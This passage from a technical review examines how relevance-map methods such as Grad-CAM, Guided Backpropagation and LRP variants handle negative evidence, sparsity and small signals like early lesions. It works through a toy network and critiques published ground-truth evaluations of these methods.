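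Each cell of Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels of a VGG-16 input. Bilinear interpolation, the usual way to enlarge the map, blends neighbouring cells, so a single bright cell becomes a spot about 30 pixels wide. A round nodule ten pixels across would cover less than a tenth of that spot and could lie several pixels from its brightest point. Lesions that survive the earlier steps therefore look much bigger than they are. Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM often highlighted larger, rounder areas of ordinary photographs than HiResCAM, which uses the same grid, so enlargement isn't the only cause.

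*Grad-CAM++* (2017) discards negative evidence even earlier, by using only positive gradients to calculate the channel weights. A version that also included negative gradients did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on photographs.

Another option is to show negative evidence in a separate map. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and repeat the calculation, which highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. This map recovers the negative values that the cut-off discarded, but those values are sums across channels, so positive evidence has already cancelled some of the negative evidence. In the example, the map shows 0.2 at the lesion's position instead of the full 1.2 from the texture channel. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related method, Contrast-CAM, which makes a separate map for a chosen rival class.

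### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient but sets the backward signal to zero at every ReLU where that signal is negative. Like the ordinary gradient, it also blocks the signal at silent neurons. If J's inputs are themselves hidden ReLU neurons, the lesion keeps its positive signal while J is active, however strong the inhibition, and the surround gets nothing. When J is silent, neither gets any signal.

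*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that Guided Backpropagation can't identify negative influence on the output. It also loses some positive evidence. If a lesion supports the class by switching off a neuron that opposes the class, the backpropagated signal is negative at that neuron and goes no further. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by an enlarged Grad-CAM map, so it leaves out any lesion missing from either map.

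The table summarises what each method does with negative evidence.

| Method | Negative evidence | How |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Kept | Vanishes if the neuron is silent along the whole path |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | Kept | Vanishes if the neuron's activation equals its baseline activation |
| Shapley values | Kept | Averaged over orders, but netted inside superpixels |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | Kept | Averaged over two orders at each neuron |
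| Occlusion | Kept | Netted inside each covered patch |
| HiResCAM | Netted | Across channels at each position |
| Grad-CAM | Netted, then discarded | Across positions and channels, before the cut-off at zero |
| Grad-CAM++ | Discarded | Negative gradients left out of the channel weights |
| Guided Backpropagation | Discarded | At every ReLU on the way back |
| Grad-CAM with reversed gradients | Shown separately | Only what remains after netting |
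| Contrast-CAM | Shown separately | In a map for a chosen rival class |

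## What a sparse relevance map does and does not show

When a relevance map has a few bright pixels on an empty background, the network may have used those pixels and ignored the rest. But positive and negative relevance may also have cancelled in the empty areas, the propagation rule may have absorbed or removed weak relevance there, or the display may be hiding it.

### Four ways to get one bright pixel

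Small changes to the example network can produce all four cases. In each row of the table, the LRP-0 heatmap has one bright lesion pixel and a hundred blank surround pixels.

| Source of sparsity | Network | Score | Relevance: lesion / each surround pixel | Score with the lesion covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inputs used | J with a neutral surround, no K | 6 | 6 / 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation | J as before, K receives 0.05 per pixel | 6 | 6 / 0 | 5 |
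| Removal by the rule | Original J and K, relevances below 0.1 dropped | 9 | 6 / 0 | 8 |
| Display | Original J and K | 9 | 6 / 0.03 | 8 |

The network in the cancellation case has the same map and the same score as the network that uses only the lesion. Each surround pixel receives −0.05 through J and +0.05 through K, which sum to zero. Covering the lesion distinguishes the two networks, because the score falls to 0 in the lesion-only network but only to 5 in the other. The score stays at 6 in both if the surround is covered instead, since J rises by 5 and K falls by 5 in the cancellation case. Keeping separate totals of positive and negative relevance during propagation back to the input would also distinguish the networks, because the surround would then show +5 and −5 in the cancellation case instead of zero.

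If the rule has dropped weak relevance, the map adds up to 6 although the score is 9. This gap is a useful warning, but biases can also cause a gap, and a rule that rescales the remaining relevance would give the lesion 9 and close it. Rerunning the calculation without dropping weak relevance is a safer test. If only the display hides the weak relevance, the values are still intact. A relevance of 0.03 is 0.5% of the maximum, about one step on a 256-level colour scale, so the surround looks blank until someone reads the values or changes the scale.

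Here only the lesion stays visible in the map. The same causes can instead erase a lesion and leave something else visible, and the usual measures of sparsity don't distinguish between the two cases.

### Measuring sparsity

The most common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of a map, sorted from the smallest, $r_{(1)}$, to the largest, $r_{(d)}$:

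$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{r_{(k)}}{\sum_i r_i}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}$$

It is 0 when all $d$ pixels have equal relevance and $1 - 1/d$ when one pixel has all of it.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure complexity instead, as the entropy of the pixels' shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_{i'} |R_{i'}|}$$

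A map concentrated on one pixel has an entropy of 0, and an even map has the maximum entropy, $\ln d$. A survey of object detectors, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), uses a simpler measure, the map's maximum divided by its mean.

Now take an X-ray divided into 100 patches. One contains a nodule and another the letter that marks the patient's left side. Suppose that the network relied on the nodule alone, and that three explanation methods give these maps:

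| Map | Nodule | Letter | Each other patch | Gini index | Entropy | Maximum / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.97 | 50.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.97 | 50.5 |
| C | 0 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 80.4 |

Only map A highlights the nodule, but maps A and B have identical scores because none of the measures depends on which patch holds the relevance. Map C assigns no relevance to the nodule and scores best.

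The Gini index and the entropy also ignore sign, so a map with −50.5 on the nodule would score as well as map A. Two maps can both score well and still disagree about which input matters. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one map assigns −1 and 0 to two inputs, and another assigns 0 and 1. Both have the lowest possible complexity, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has the highest.

One measure, effective complexity, does involve the network. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of such measures, describes it as the smallest number of top-ranked features that must stay in place to keep the model's expected loss within a tolerance. Map A would need one patch, while Map C would need all 100 because it ranks the nodule last. The measure therefore mixes sparsity with faithfulness, since a high value could mean either that the network uses many inputs or that the map ranks them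 badly. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, includes this measure alongside a normalised entropy and the fraction of features above a threshold.

Complexity can also refer to spatial pattern. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how much of a map consists of rapid changes from pixel to pixel. A single bright pixel is complex by this measure and an even glow is simple, whereas entropy ranks them the other way round. Preferring "simple" maps can therefore favour or penalise a map of a small lesion, depending on the definition.

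### File size as a measure of quality

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) made an early argument for sparse maps in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They wrote that a good heatmap should highlight only the relevant parts of the image, and reasoned that such a map should compress well. They used three methods to make heatmaps for photographs from three collections, saved the heatmaps as image files, and compared the average file sizes.

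| Method | PNG | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (size of the gradient) | 177–183 | 22–25 |
| Deconvolution (score sent back through the filters, negative signals dropped) | 164–167 | 18–20 |
| LRP (alpha-2-beta-1) | 154–155 | 13–14 |

The ranking by file size matched a faithfulness test in which Samek and colleagues replaced the most relevant nine-by-nine-pixel blocks with random values and recorded how far the classifier's score fell. But they compared only three methods, and with others the smaller files may not belong to the more faithful maps. The sensitivity maps looked close to random on two of the collections, and random patterns compress badly, so file size here mostly separated noisy maps from less noisy ones.

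In a later comparison, LRP heatmaps had larger file sizes than occlusion heatmaps. *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) quotes averages of 1,828 bytes for LRP and 698 for occlusion on VGG-16, and 2,928 and 694 bytes on ResNet-50. Occlusion maps have less detail, so they compress well. A file can therefore be small because the method is too coarse to outline a small lesion.

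### Why epsilon and alpha-2-beta-1 make maps sparser

The epsilon rule absorbs a larger fraction of a neuron's relevance when the neuron's sum is small. Suppose one neuron has a sum of 10 and a hundred others have sums of 0.1 each. Each neuron has its own single input, and the score is the total of the sums, 20. LRP-0 gives the strong neuron's input half of the relevance. With ε = 0.1, the strong neuron passes on 99% of its relevance and each weak one passes on only half, so the strong input's share of the map rises to 66% and the Gini index rises from 0.49 to 0.65. This improves the map if the weak inputs are all noise, but if one of them is an early sign of disease, the rule halves its relevance too.

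Dawoud and colleagues explain that the larger denominator eliminates weak or contradictory contributors. This is true of whole neurons but not of the inputs within one, because all the inputs to a neuron shrink by the same factor. The epsilon rule can therefore keep a weak input to a strong neuron, yet it may remove a strong input to a neuron with contradictory inputs, such as the lesion detector J. In the original example, setting ε = 1 weakens J much more than K, so the lesion loses relevance and the map becomes less sparse, with the Gini index falling from 0.66 to 0.38.

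Alpha-2-beta-1 makes maps sparser by cancellation. An input that excites some neurons and inhibits others gets positive relevance from the first group and negative relevance from the second. Background texture probably has these mixed effects more often than the pattern a detector responds to, which would explain why Montavon and colleagues found the rule useful when z+ maps were too diffuse. The rule also makes the map sparser in the example. The surround loses one unit of relevance for inhibiting J, the lesion's share rises from 1/9 to 2/9, and the Gini index rises from 0.10 to 0.21.

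But a lesion can also inhibit a neuron, as it did with the texture neuron M. If the network has two such neurons, alpha-2-beta-1 gives the lesion a relevance of 2 through J and −1 through each of them, so its total is zero, while the z+ map would still show 1.

### Pruned LRP

Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, add an explicit sparsity step to the backward pass. They were interested in data such as genome sequences, where people can't tell signal from noise by looking. Their method removes neurons only from the explanation of a single input and leaves the network unchanged.

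At each hidden layer, the method first assigns relevance with the usual composite of rules. It then sorts the neurons by relevance, treating positive and negative values separately, and sets the smallest values to zero until the removed relevance reaches a chosen proportion $p$ of the total. Finally, it redistributes the removed relevance to the remaining neurons, so the total stays the same. One version, PLRP-λ, multiplies the remaining values by a common factor of about $1/(1-p)$. The other, PLRP-M, sets the activations of the removed neurons to zero and applies the propagation rule again. The method does not prune the input layer, because that would amount to hiding weak pixels.

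As an alternative to a fixed proportion, Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues suggest stopping when an extra unit of sparsity requires removing more than one unit of relevance.

In the example network, J has a relevance of 1 and K has 8. With $p = 0.15$, the method may remove up to 1.35 of the total 9, so it removes J and gives all 9 to K. The lesion then gets nothing, although LRP-0 would have passed 6 from J to the lesion. With $p = 0.10$, the limit would be 0.9 and the method would keep J. Pruning compares neurons by their relevance after inhibition, so a strong signal in an inhibitory surround can look negligible at that layer.

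Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested values of $p$ from 0 to 0.95 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They used 3,900 ImageNet photographs and a second collection, ECSSD, in which people had outlined the main object precisely. The Gini index rose sharply even when $p$ was below 0.2. The proportion of relevance inside the outlined object also rose, then fell at higher values of $p$ as the method began to prune relevance inside the object. PLRP-λ improved both measures more than PLRP-M, partly because PLRP-M can flip the sign of a neuron's relevance. In a test on ten images, PLRP-λ maps also changed less than ordinary LRP maps when the input changed slightly.

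In most settings, the sparse maps were slightly less faithful than those from ordinary LRP. When the experimenters removed pixels in order of relevance, the score at first fell about as steeply as with ordinary LRP, but it fell more slowly once they reached the less important pixels. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues consider this consistent with their aim of keeping only the most important features. The loss is more serious for an early sign of disease, since a weak sign is likely to be among the lower-ranked features.

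The genome experiment, however, gives some evidence that pruning can preserve weak signals. The networks classified artificial 250-letter sequences containing known, planted patterns. In one example, pruning kept letters inside a pattern even where they had less relevance than noise elsewhere, which a simple threshold on the finished map would not have done. A weak input can survive if it feeds a neuron with high relevance. Pruned LRP is therefore more likely to preserve the faint parts of a strong pattern, such as a nodule's blurred edge, than a faint pattern with its own weakly active detector, which may be the case for an isolated early lesion.

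### Networks that use fewer inputs

Training can also make the network itself ignore weak signals, in which case a map that leaves them blank is correct. Chalasani and colleagues studied adversarial training, which alters each training example by the small change that most increases the network's error. They proved that, in one-layer networks, this tends to shrink the weights of features whose average association with the label is weaker than the size of the allowed change. If the allowed change is 0.1, a feature with an average association of 0.05 loses weight on average, but the proof does not establish this for a feature with an association of 0.5.

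Experiments on deeper networks showed a similar effect. On CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps rose by 0.081 and accuracy fell by 0.57%. On Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), the index rose by 0.06 but accuracy fell by 4.7%. A standard penalty on large weights increased sparsity much less on both datasets.

Chalasani and colleagues want weakly relevant features to get negligible attributions. That makes sense for explaining a loan decision, one of their examples. But in screening for early disease, a weakly relevant feature may be the one doctors care about. Occluding it would confirm that the network no longer uses it, but measuring how much this change has harmed patients would require a separate accuracy test on early cases.

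Montavon and colleagues also recommend keeping biases at zero or below during training, partly because negative biases make activations sparser. A negative bias can stop a detector from activating when it receives only a faint signal from a lesion.

### What the display hides

Preparing a relevance map for viewing can remove a lesion that the calculated map contains. The most common step is dividing every value by the largest. If one pixel on the letter marker has a relevance of 50 and the lesion's pixels have 0.09, the lesion's scaled values are less than half a step on a 256-level scale and round to zero. Capping all values at 1 before scaling would raise the lesion to 9% of the range, but hiding everything below 1% of the original maximum would remove it.

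Smoothing spreads a small signal out. If a lesion pixel has a relevance of 6 and the pixels around it have 0.03, it is 200 times as strong as its neighbours. Averaging over windows of five by five pixels lowers the peak to 0.27, only nine times the background.

Montavon and colleagues suggest reducing noise more gently by explaining several copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, then realigning the maps and averaging them. A lesion with stable relevance keeps its position and strength. But if its signal is the largest value in its max-pooling window in only three of nine shifted copies, its relevance in the averaged map is a third of what it was in those three.

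When a medical image is larger than the network's input, a relevance map can be made by sliding the network across the image and adding up the maps from all positions. Pixels near the edge fall inside fewer windows, so fewer maps contribute to their totals. With 224-pixel windows moved in steps of 112 pixels, a pixel in the middle gets relevance from four windows and one in the corner from only one. The same lesion could therefore look four times fainter in the corner, unless the total at each pixel is divided by the number of windows that cover it.

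Averaging relevance over anatomical regions can hide a lesion. If a region of 10,000 pixels contains a 100-pixel lesion with a relevance of 0.5 per pixel and zero relevance elsewhere, its average is 0.005. A neighbouring region with a relevance of 0.01 at every pixel ranks higher, though each of its pixels has one-fiftieth the relevance of a lesion pixel.

Some displays use the heatmap as a mask, multiplying each pixel's relevance by its original brightness. Montavon and colleagues propose this for cluttered scenes because it shows the pattern itself. But a lesion with pixel values of zero stays black, whatever its relevance.

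### Readability against weak signals

The argument for sparsity is that it makes explanations easier for people to use. Bhatt and colleagues point out that people can't process much information at once, so an explanation that involves every input may be faithful but unhelpful. Noise can also be harmful in medicine, because a doctor who has to check dozens of faint specks may miss the one that matters.

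There is less evidence that sparser maps help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested whether complexity could explain why heatmaps failed to help people understand classifiers of ImageNet photographs, and found that it did not. It leaves open whether the complexity measure matched human vision poorly or complexity was not the main problem. Dawoud and colleagues revealed photographs to people piece by piece, starting with the most relevant pixels, and asked them to name the object. Occlusion, LRP and a third method helped about equally, although they often highlighted different regions. The 102 photographs showed subjects such as eagles and school buses, so the result is weak evidence about how well these methods help people find a small lesion.

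Researchers also disagree about whether the specks in a detailed map are noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ReLU networks can depend on individual pixels, so a grainy gradient map may accurately describe a network with abrupt responses. In their account, methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by explaining a simplified substitute for the network, which makes the maps less faithful. They also trained networks with a smoother version of the ReLU and got simpler gradient maps without smoothing the explanation afterwards. Because this changes the network itself, the smoother network would need its own test on small lesions.

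Some newer methods look for the smallest set of image regions that accounts for a prediction. *Less is More* (2025) reports clearer and more faithful maps from this approach, partly because it removes redundant regions. But if either of two nodules in a scan is enough for the diagnosis, the smallest set contains only one of them, even though a doctor planning treatment needs to see both.

A sparsity score is most useful alongside a test that runs the network. For networks with some weights removed, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports both the Gini index and the fall in accuracy as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. For small signals, such a test should also cover regions that the sparse map leaves blank. Comparing pruned LRP maps at several values of $p$ is also worthwhile, because in the example network the lesion disappears once $p$ reaches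 1/9, and a reader who saw only the map for $p = 0.15$ would have no reason to look for it.

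## Experiments in which the location of the signal is known

Researchers cannot fully check a heatmap of a real X-ray, because they don't know in advance which pixels the network used. Some experiments therefore use inputs in which a known region determines the right answer. Researchers train a network on these inputs, confirm that it answers correctly, and measure how much relevance each explanation method assigns to that region.

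### Measuring localisation and faithfulness

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two measures of localisation. Both start from a map with one non-negative value per pixel and a mask $M$, the set of pixels that belong to the signal. Relevance mass accuracy is the mask's share of the total relevance:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} R_i}{\sum_i R_i}$$

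Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If the mask has 100 pixels and 60 of the map's 100 most relevant pixels fall inside it, the score is 0.6. On both measures, an uninformative map scores about the mask's share of the image area, so the same score is further above chance for a small object than for a large one.

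The two measures can give different results for a faint lesion. In the example network, the lesion's mass accuracy is 0.67 under LRP-0 and 0.11 under z+. Rank accuracy is 1 in both cases because the lesion is still the brightest pixel. Rank accuracy falls only when another pixel becomes brighter than the lesion.

Faithfulness tests don't need a mask. Gibaru and Nyiri divide each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blur them one by one, recording the class score as they go. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly when they blur the highest-ranked patches first, and stay high for a long time when they blur the lowest-ranked first. ABPC is the area under the lowest-first curve minus the area under the highest-first curve, and is about zero for a random map.

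This measure depends only on the order of the patches. In the example network, removing the inputs one at a time gives an average score of 4.0 if the lesion is removed first and 7.4 if it is removed last. LRP-0 and z+ both rank the lesion first and the surround pixels equally, so they get the same gap of 3.4, although one gives the lesion six times as much relevance as the other.

### A single node in a small graph

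In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) planted signals of different extents in artificial graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as proteins linked by their interactions. For each task they made 300 graphs, gave every node a small random value, and then raised the values of the signal nodes in one class and lowered them in the other. Each of the three main layers of their network updates every node from its own value and the sum of its neighbours' values. The network then averages over all nodes and classifies the whole graph.

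In one task, the signal is a single node out of eight. The other tasks spread it over a hub and its neighbours, a connected group of five nodes (a pathway), or a chain of five nodes along which it gets stronger (a cascade). The first run compared the epsilon rule with three other methods, and the second compared four LRP rules. The table gives the results for the epsilon rule, which appears in both runs.

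| Task | Signal nodes | Network accuracy, run 1 / run 2 | Signal node ranked first, run 1 / run 2 | Relevance on signal nodes, run 1 / run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 1 of 8 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.16 |
| Hub | hub and neighbours, of 10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.97 |
| Pathway | 5 of 12 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.89 |
| Cascade | 5 of 12 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.87 |

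The other rules did little better on the single node in the second run. Alpha-beta and gamma ranked it first in 33% of the graphs and z+ in 27%. No rule gave it more than 23% of the relevance, compared with 12.5% if relevance were spread evenly over the eight nodes. The node was among the top five in 69% to 80% of the graphs, but a random ranking would put it there 62.5% of the time. Higgins and colleagues conclude that none of the rules reliably captures a very sparse signal.

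The first run doesn't support such a general conclusion. In that run, the epsilon rule put 65% of the relevance on the single node, 5.2 times what the node would get if relevance were spread evenly. The pathway's 72% is only 1.7 times its even share. Relative to chance, LRP located the single node better than the pathway.

The runs differ most obviously in the network's accuracy. Higgins and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of the task, but the network in the first run solved the same task perfectly. Misclassified graphs can't explain all of the attribution failures, though. The reported rates are multiples of 1/45, which implies 45 test graphs, of which the network classified 36 correctly. Even the best rules ranked the true node first in only 15 graphs, so they missed it in at least 21 of those 36.

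Those misses could still be due to a weaker network. One node's value determines the correct answer, so a network that gets a fifth of the graphs wrong has probably not learned to rely on that node alone. A correct relevance map of such a network would also assign relevance to other nodes. Changing the true node's value and measuring the change in the network's score would help distinguish a poor explanation from a poor network, but the study doesn't include this test.

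In the first run, plain gradients ranked the single node first in every graph, while LRP and Integrated Gradients did so in only 70%. But plain gradients put only 27% of their total attribution on that node, compared with 65% for the other two methods. Some of LRP's misses may be due to the sign of the node's relevance rather than a lost signal. The test for first place uses the highest score, while the test for the top five uses absolute size, so a node with large negative relevance would fail the first and pass the second. LRP ranked the node in the top five in every graph. The gradient method's shares of positive and absolute attribution are identical in every task, which suggests that it used absolute values and so avoided this problem.

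On the distributed signals in the second run, epsilon and gamma ranked a signal node first in every graph and put 87% to 98% of the relevance on signal nodes. Alpha-beta and z+ ranked one first in only 60% to 64% of the graphs, and z+ put 56% to 59% of the relevance on signal nodes. A simpler explanation than inhibition for the loss under z+ is that the rule, as used in this study, sets negative input values to zero before it divides the relevance. In one of the two classes the signal nodes have mostly negative values, so they get no relevance. Because the classes are balanced, this alone could make z+ miss the signal in about half the graphs.

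Zero-valued inputs may also matter in the second part of the study, which uses gene activity in breast tissue. These data have no planted signal, but four of the genes have a well-known role in cancer. Integrated Gradients assigned each of these genes an average attribution of zero and assigned much more to their neighbours in a protein network. Higgins and colleagues call this pattern an "eye of the storm" and take it as a sign that the signal is spread over the neighbourhood.

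Plain gradients, however, gave clearly non-zero values to two of the four genes, ESR1 and TP53. An input that always equals the baseline gets zero attribution but can still have a non-zero gradient, so these genes may have entered the network as zeros, for instance because of missing data. If so, their zero attribution is not evidence of where the biological signal lies.

### Small objects in rendered scenes

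Arras and colleagues had earlier tested explanations on computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a grey surface. Each scene comes with questions, such as what a tiny cyan sphere is made of. For 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on one object, and the program that renders the scene also records which pixels belong to that object. The network processes the image in four convolutional layers and combines the result with the question in fully connected layers. It answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the comparison of methods uses only those.

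The network's input is 128 by 128 pixels. Small target objects cover 189 pixels on average, or 1.2% of the image, and large ones cover 679, or 4.1%. The smallest target has 40 visible pixels. The table compares the results for all targets with those for targets of at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy, all / over 1,000 pixels | Rank accuracy, all / over 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (z+, with the Deep Taylor rule for pixels) | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
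| Excitation Backprop (z+ in every layer) | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.55 |

LRP's mass accuracy depends least on the size of the target. It is 0.06 higher for the largest targets, compared with 0.33 higher for the plain gradient. This is evidence, though not very strong, against a general loss of small signals under z+. Arras and colleagues give no separate result for small objects, and their threshold of 1,000 pixels also excludes most of the large ones. They chose it partly to remove objects hidden behind others, so size and visibility change together. LRP's mean of 0.85 for all targets is also below its median of 0.91, so a minority of maps do much worse.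 Those could be the maps of the smallest objects, but we can't tell from the published averages.

The way the study combines colour channels may also hide losses. Each pixel has a relevance for red, green and blue. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of reducing these to one value and reported the best result for each method. For LRP's mass accuracy, the best way was to sum the squares of the three relevances. Squaring increases the share of a few strong pixels relative to many weak ones. In the example network, it would raise the mass accuracy of the z+ map from 0.11 to 0.61 without changing the explanation, because the surround's relevance consists of a hundred small values. LRP's 0.85 is therefore the target's share of the squared relevance, not of the relevance itself.

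Grad-CAM had the opposite problem and spread its relevance too widely. Its map in this network has only 7 by 7 cells. Even if all the relevance were in one cell centred on an average small object, less than half of it would fall inside the object's outline after the map was enlarged. Some Grad-CAM maps were zero everywhere. Arras and colleagues left these out of the averages, so the published figures omit the cases in which Grad-CAM lost the signal completely.

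The network is also less likely than VGG-16 to lose a small signal in its convolutional layers. Based on the filter sizes and steps, a neuron in the last of its four convolutional layers has a receptive field 31 pixels wide. An average small object fills about a fifth of that field, a far larger share than a ten-pixel nodule fills in the last layers of VGG-16. Other objects can still inhibit the signal in the fully connected layers, which receive information from the whole image.

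Using the epsilon rule in every layer gave very poor results, although it worked well on the distributed signals in graphs. Arras and colleagues suspect the structure of image networks is responsible. One plausible reason is that the artificial graphs have at most 12 input values, while an image has thousands of neighbouring pixels whose positive and negative relevances can alternate. A ranking of rules from one kind of network may therefore not apply to another.

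Integrated Gradients did much better when its baseline resembled the background. Its mass accuracy was 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with a baseline of the average colour. The average colour of these scenes is close to the grey of the surface, so most of the background hardly differs from the baseline and gets little relevance. Healthy tissue has no uniform colour that a baseline could match in this way.

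Even in this controlled setting, the mask marks where the right answer lies, which may not be what the network used. In one example, the network answers "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball. Every method gives the ball a mass accuracy of 0.0, and the maps suggest that the network used a small brown cylinder instead. The comparison therefore includes only correct answers, but a network can also be right for the wrong reason, or can process several objects before selecting one. On average, LRP put 85% of its squared relevance on the target and 96% on all objects together, so most of the remainder was on other objects rather than the background.

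Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy rose slightly, to 0.87. It also rose, to 0.90, when they kept only answers to which the network gave a probability above 0.99999. Where LRP places relevance therefore depends partly on how certain the network is.

They also argue that these results count against the finding of Sixt and colleagues that z+ maps hardly depend on the class. However, the question enters this network before the fully connected layers and changes their activations, which alone can produce different z+ maps for two questions about the same scene. Comparing the maps of two possible answers to the same question would test the finding more directly.

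### Large animals in photographs

Gibaru and Nyiri measured mass accuracy for VGG-16 on 200 photographs of cats and dogs with outlines of the animal. Their version of mass accuracy uses absolute, not squared, relevance. They measured ABPC on 200 other photographs. The last column of the table comes from their comparison, described earlier, of the maps for the two highest-scoring classes.

| Rule | Score left to biases | Negative share of the map | ABPC | Mass accuracy | Correlation between classes |
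|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-2-beta-1, with the LRPN repair | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Weights that follow activity | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The random map has a mass accuracy of 0.577 because the animals fill about 58% of the photographs. LRP-0 closes 38% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, z+ 57%, alpha-2-beta-1 66% and the Sinkhorn method 15%. The rules therefore differ more than they appear to from the raw scores.

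The low ABPC of LRP-0 is consistent with the cancellation within patches described earlier. However, LRP-0 does clearly better than a random map on mass accuracy, which uses absolute values and so avoids cancellation. The LRP-0 map therefore contains some information about where the animal is. Ranking the patches by their absolute relevance would show how much of the low ABPC comes from cancellation.

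The results for ConvNeXt-Tiny suggest that signed relevance isn't always a handicap. LRP-0 had an ABPC of 0.216 in that network, the same as z+ with the repair, while gradient times input had 0.063. In VGG-16, LRP-0 and gradient times input are identical, and both had 0.053. LRP-0 therefore had low faithfulness only in the network where it is the same as gradient times input.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the weights that follow activity were the most faithful, with an ABPC of 0.249. When Gibaru and Nyiri blurred all but the 10% of pixels to which these weights gave the most relevance, the network still recognised 47% of the photographs it had classified correctly before, compared with 41% for z+ with the repair. Rescaling the activities in each layer to run from 0 to 1 raised the 47% to 53%.

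Because these objects are so large, the experiments test cancellation rather than the loss of small signals. Gibaru and Nyiri also looked at parts of the animal separately, but even the head typically filled 21% of the photograph. z+ assigned the head 51% of the pixel relevance, and 2.5 times as much per unit of area as the body. z+ can therefore pick out a part of a large object, but the head is still over a hundred times the area of a round ten-pixel nodule.

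ABPC could be useful for testing whether maps find small signals if the images contained them. If all the evidence for a class is in one patch, a map that ranks this patch first gets an ABPC close to 1, and a map that ranks it last gets one close to −1. In a photograph of a large dog, many patches support the class, so ranking one of them wrongly makes little difference to the score.

### Varying the inhibition from the surround

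None of these experiments isolates the inhibitory effect of the signal's surroundings, so they do not test Böhle and colleagues' argument that healthy tissue can make a small lesion fade. Higgins and colleagues vary how many nodes carry the signal, but the graph and the trained network also change. Arras and colleagues use scenes with different objects around the target, but they group their results by size and certainty, not by what is nearby. Gibaru and Nyiri vary neither the size of the signal nor its surroundings.

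A direct test would place the same lesion in surroundings that inhibit its detector by different amounts. The example network shows what to expect if the lesion always contributes 6 to J and K stays at 8.

| Surround's contribution to J | Score | Lesion's share of relevance, LRP-0 | Lesion's share of relevance, z+ | Fall in score when the lesion is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 50% | 33% | 4 |
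| −5 | 9 | 67% | 11% | 1 |
| −5.9 | 8.1 | 74% | 1% | 0.1 |

As inhibition increases, the lesion's share of the relevance rises under LRP-0 and falls almost to zero under z+. LRP-0 would therefore have the higher mass accuracy in every row. A test that covers the lesion and measures the fall in the score would favour z+, because the relevance z+ assigns to the lesion equals that fall in every row. A researcher who measured only mass accuracy would conclude that z+ loses the signal, although the network uses the signal less and less.

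In a real network, different tissue around the lesion would change K as well as J. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to record the excitatory and inhibitory inputs to the neurons that respond to the lesion. Each neuron's surviving share can be calculated from these inputs, and LRP already computes the contributions that add up to them. Rendered scenes would suit this test because a program can keep an object and its position fixed and change only the objects around it.

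## Focal lesions and early disease in medical images

Clinical studies show where relevance falls in real tissue, though they have no planted signal to measure it against. In several of them, small lesions or subtle changes received little or no relevance.

### Multiple sclerosis lesions away from the ventricles

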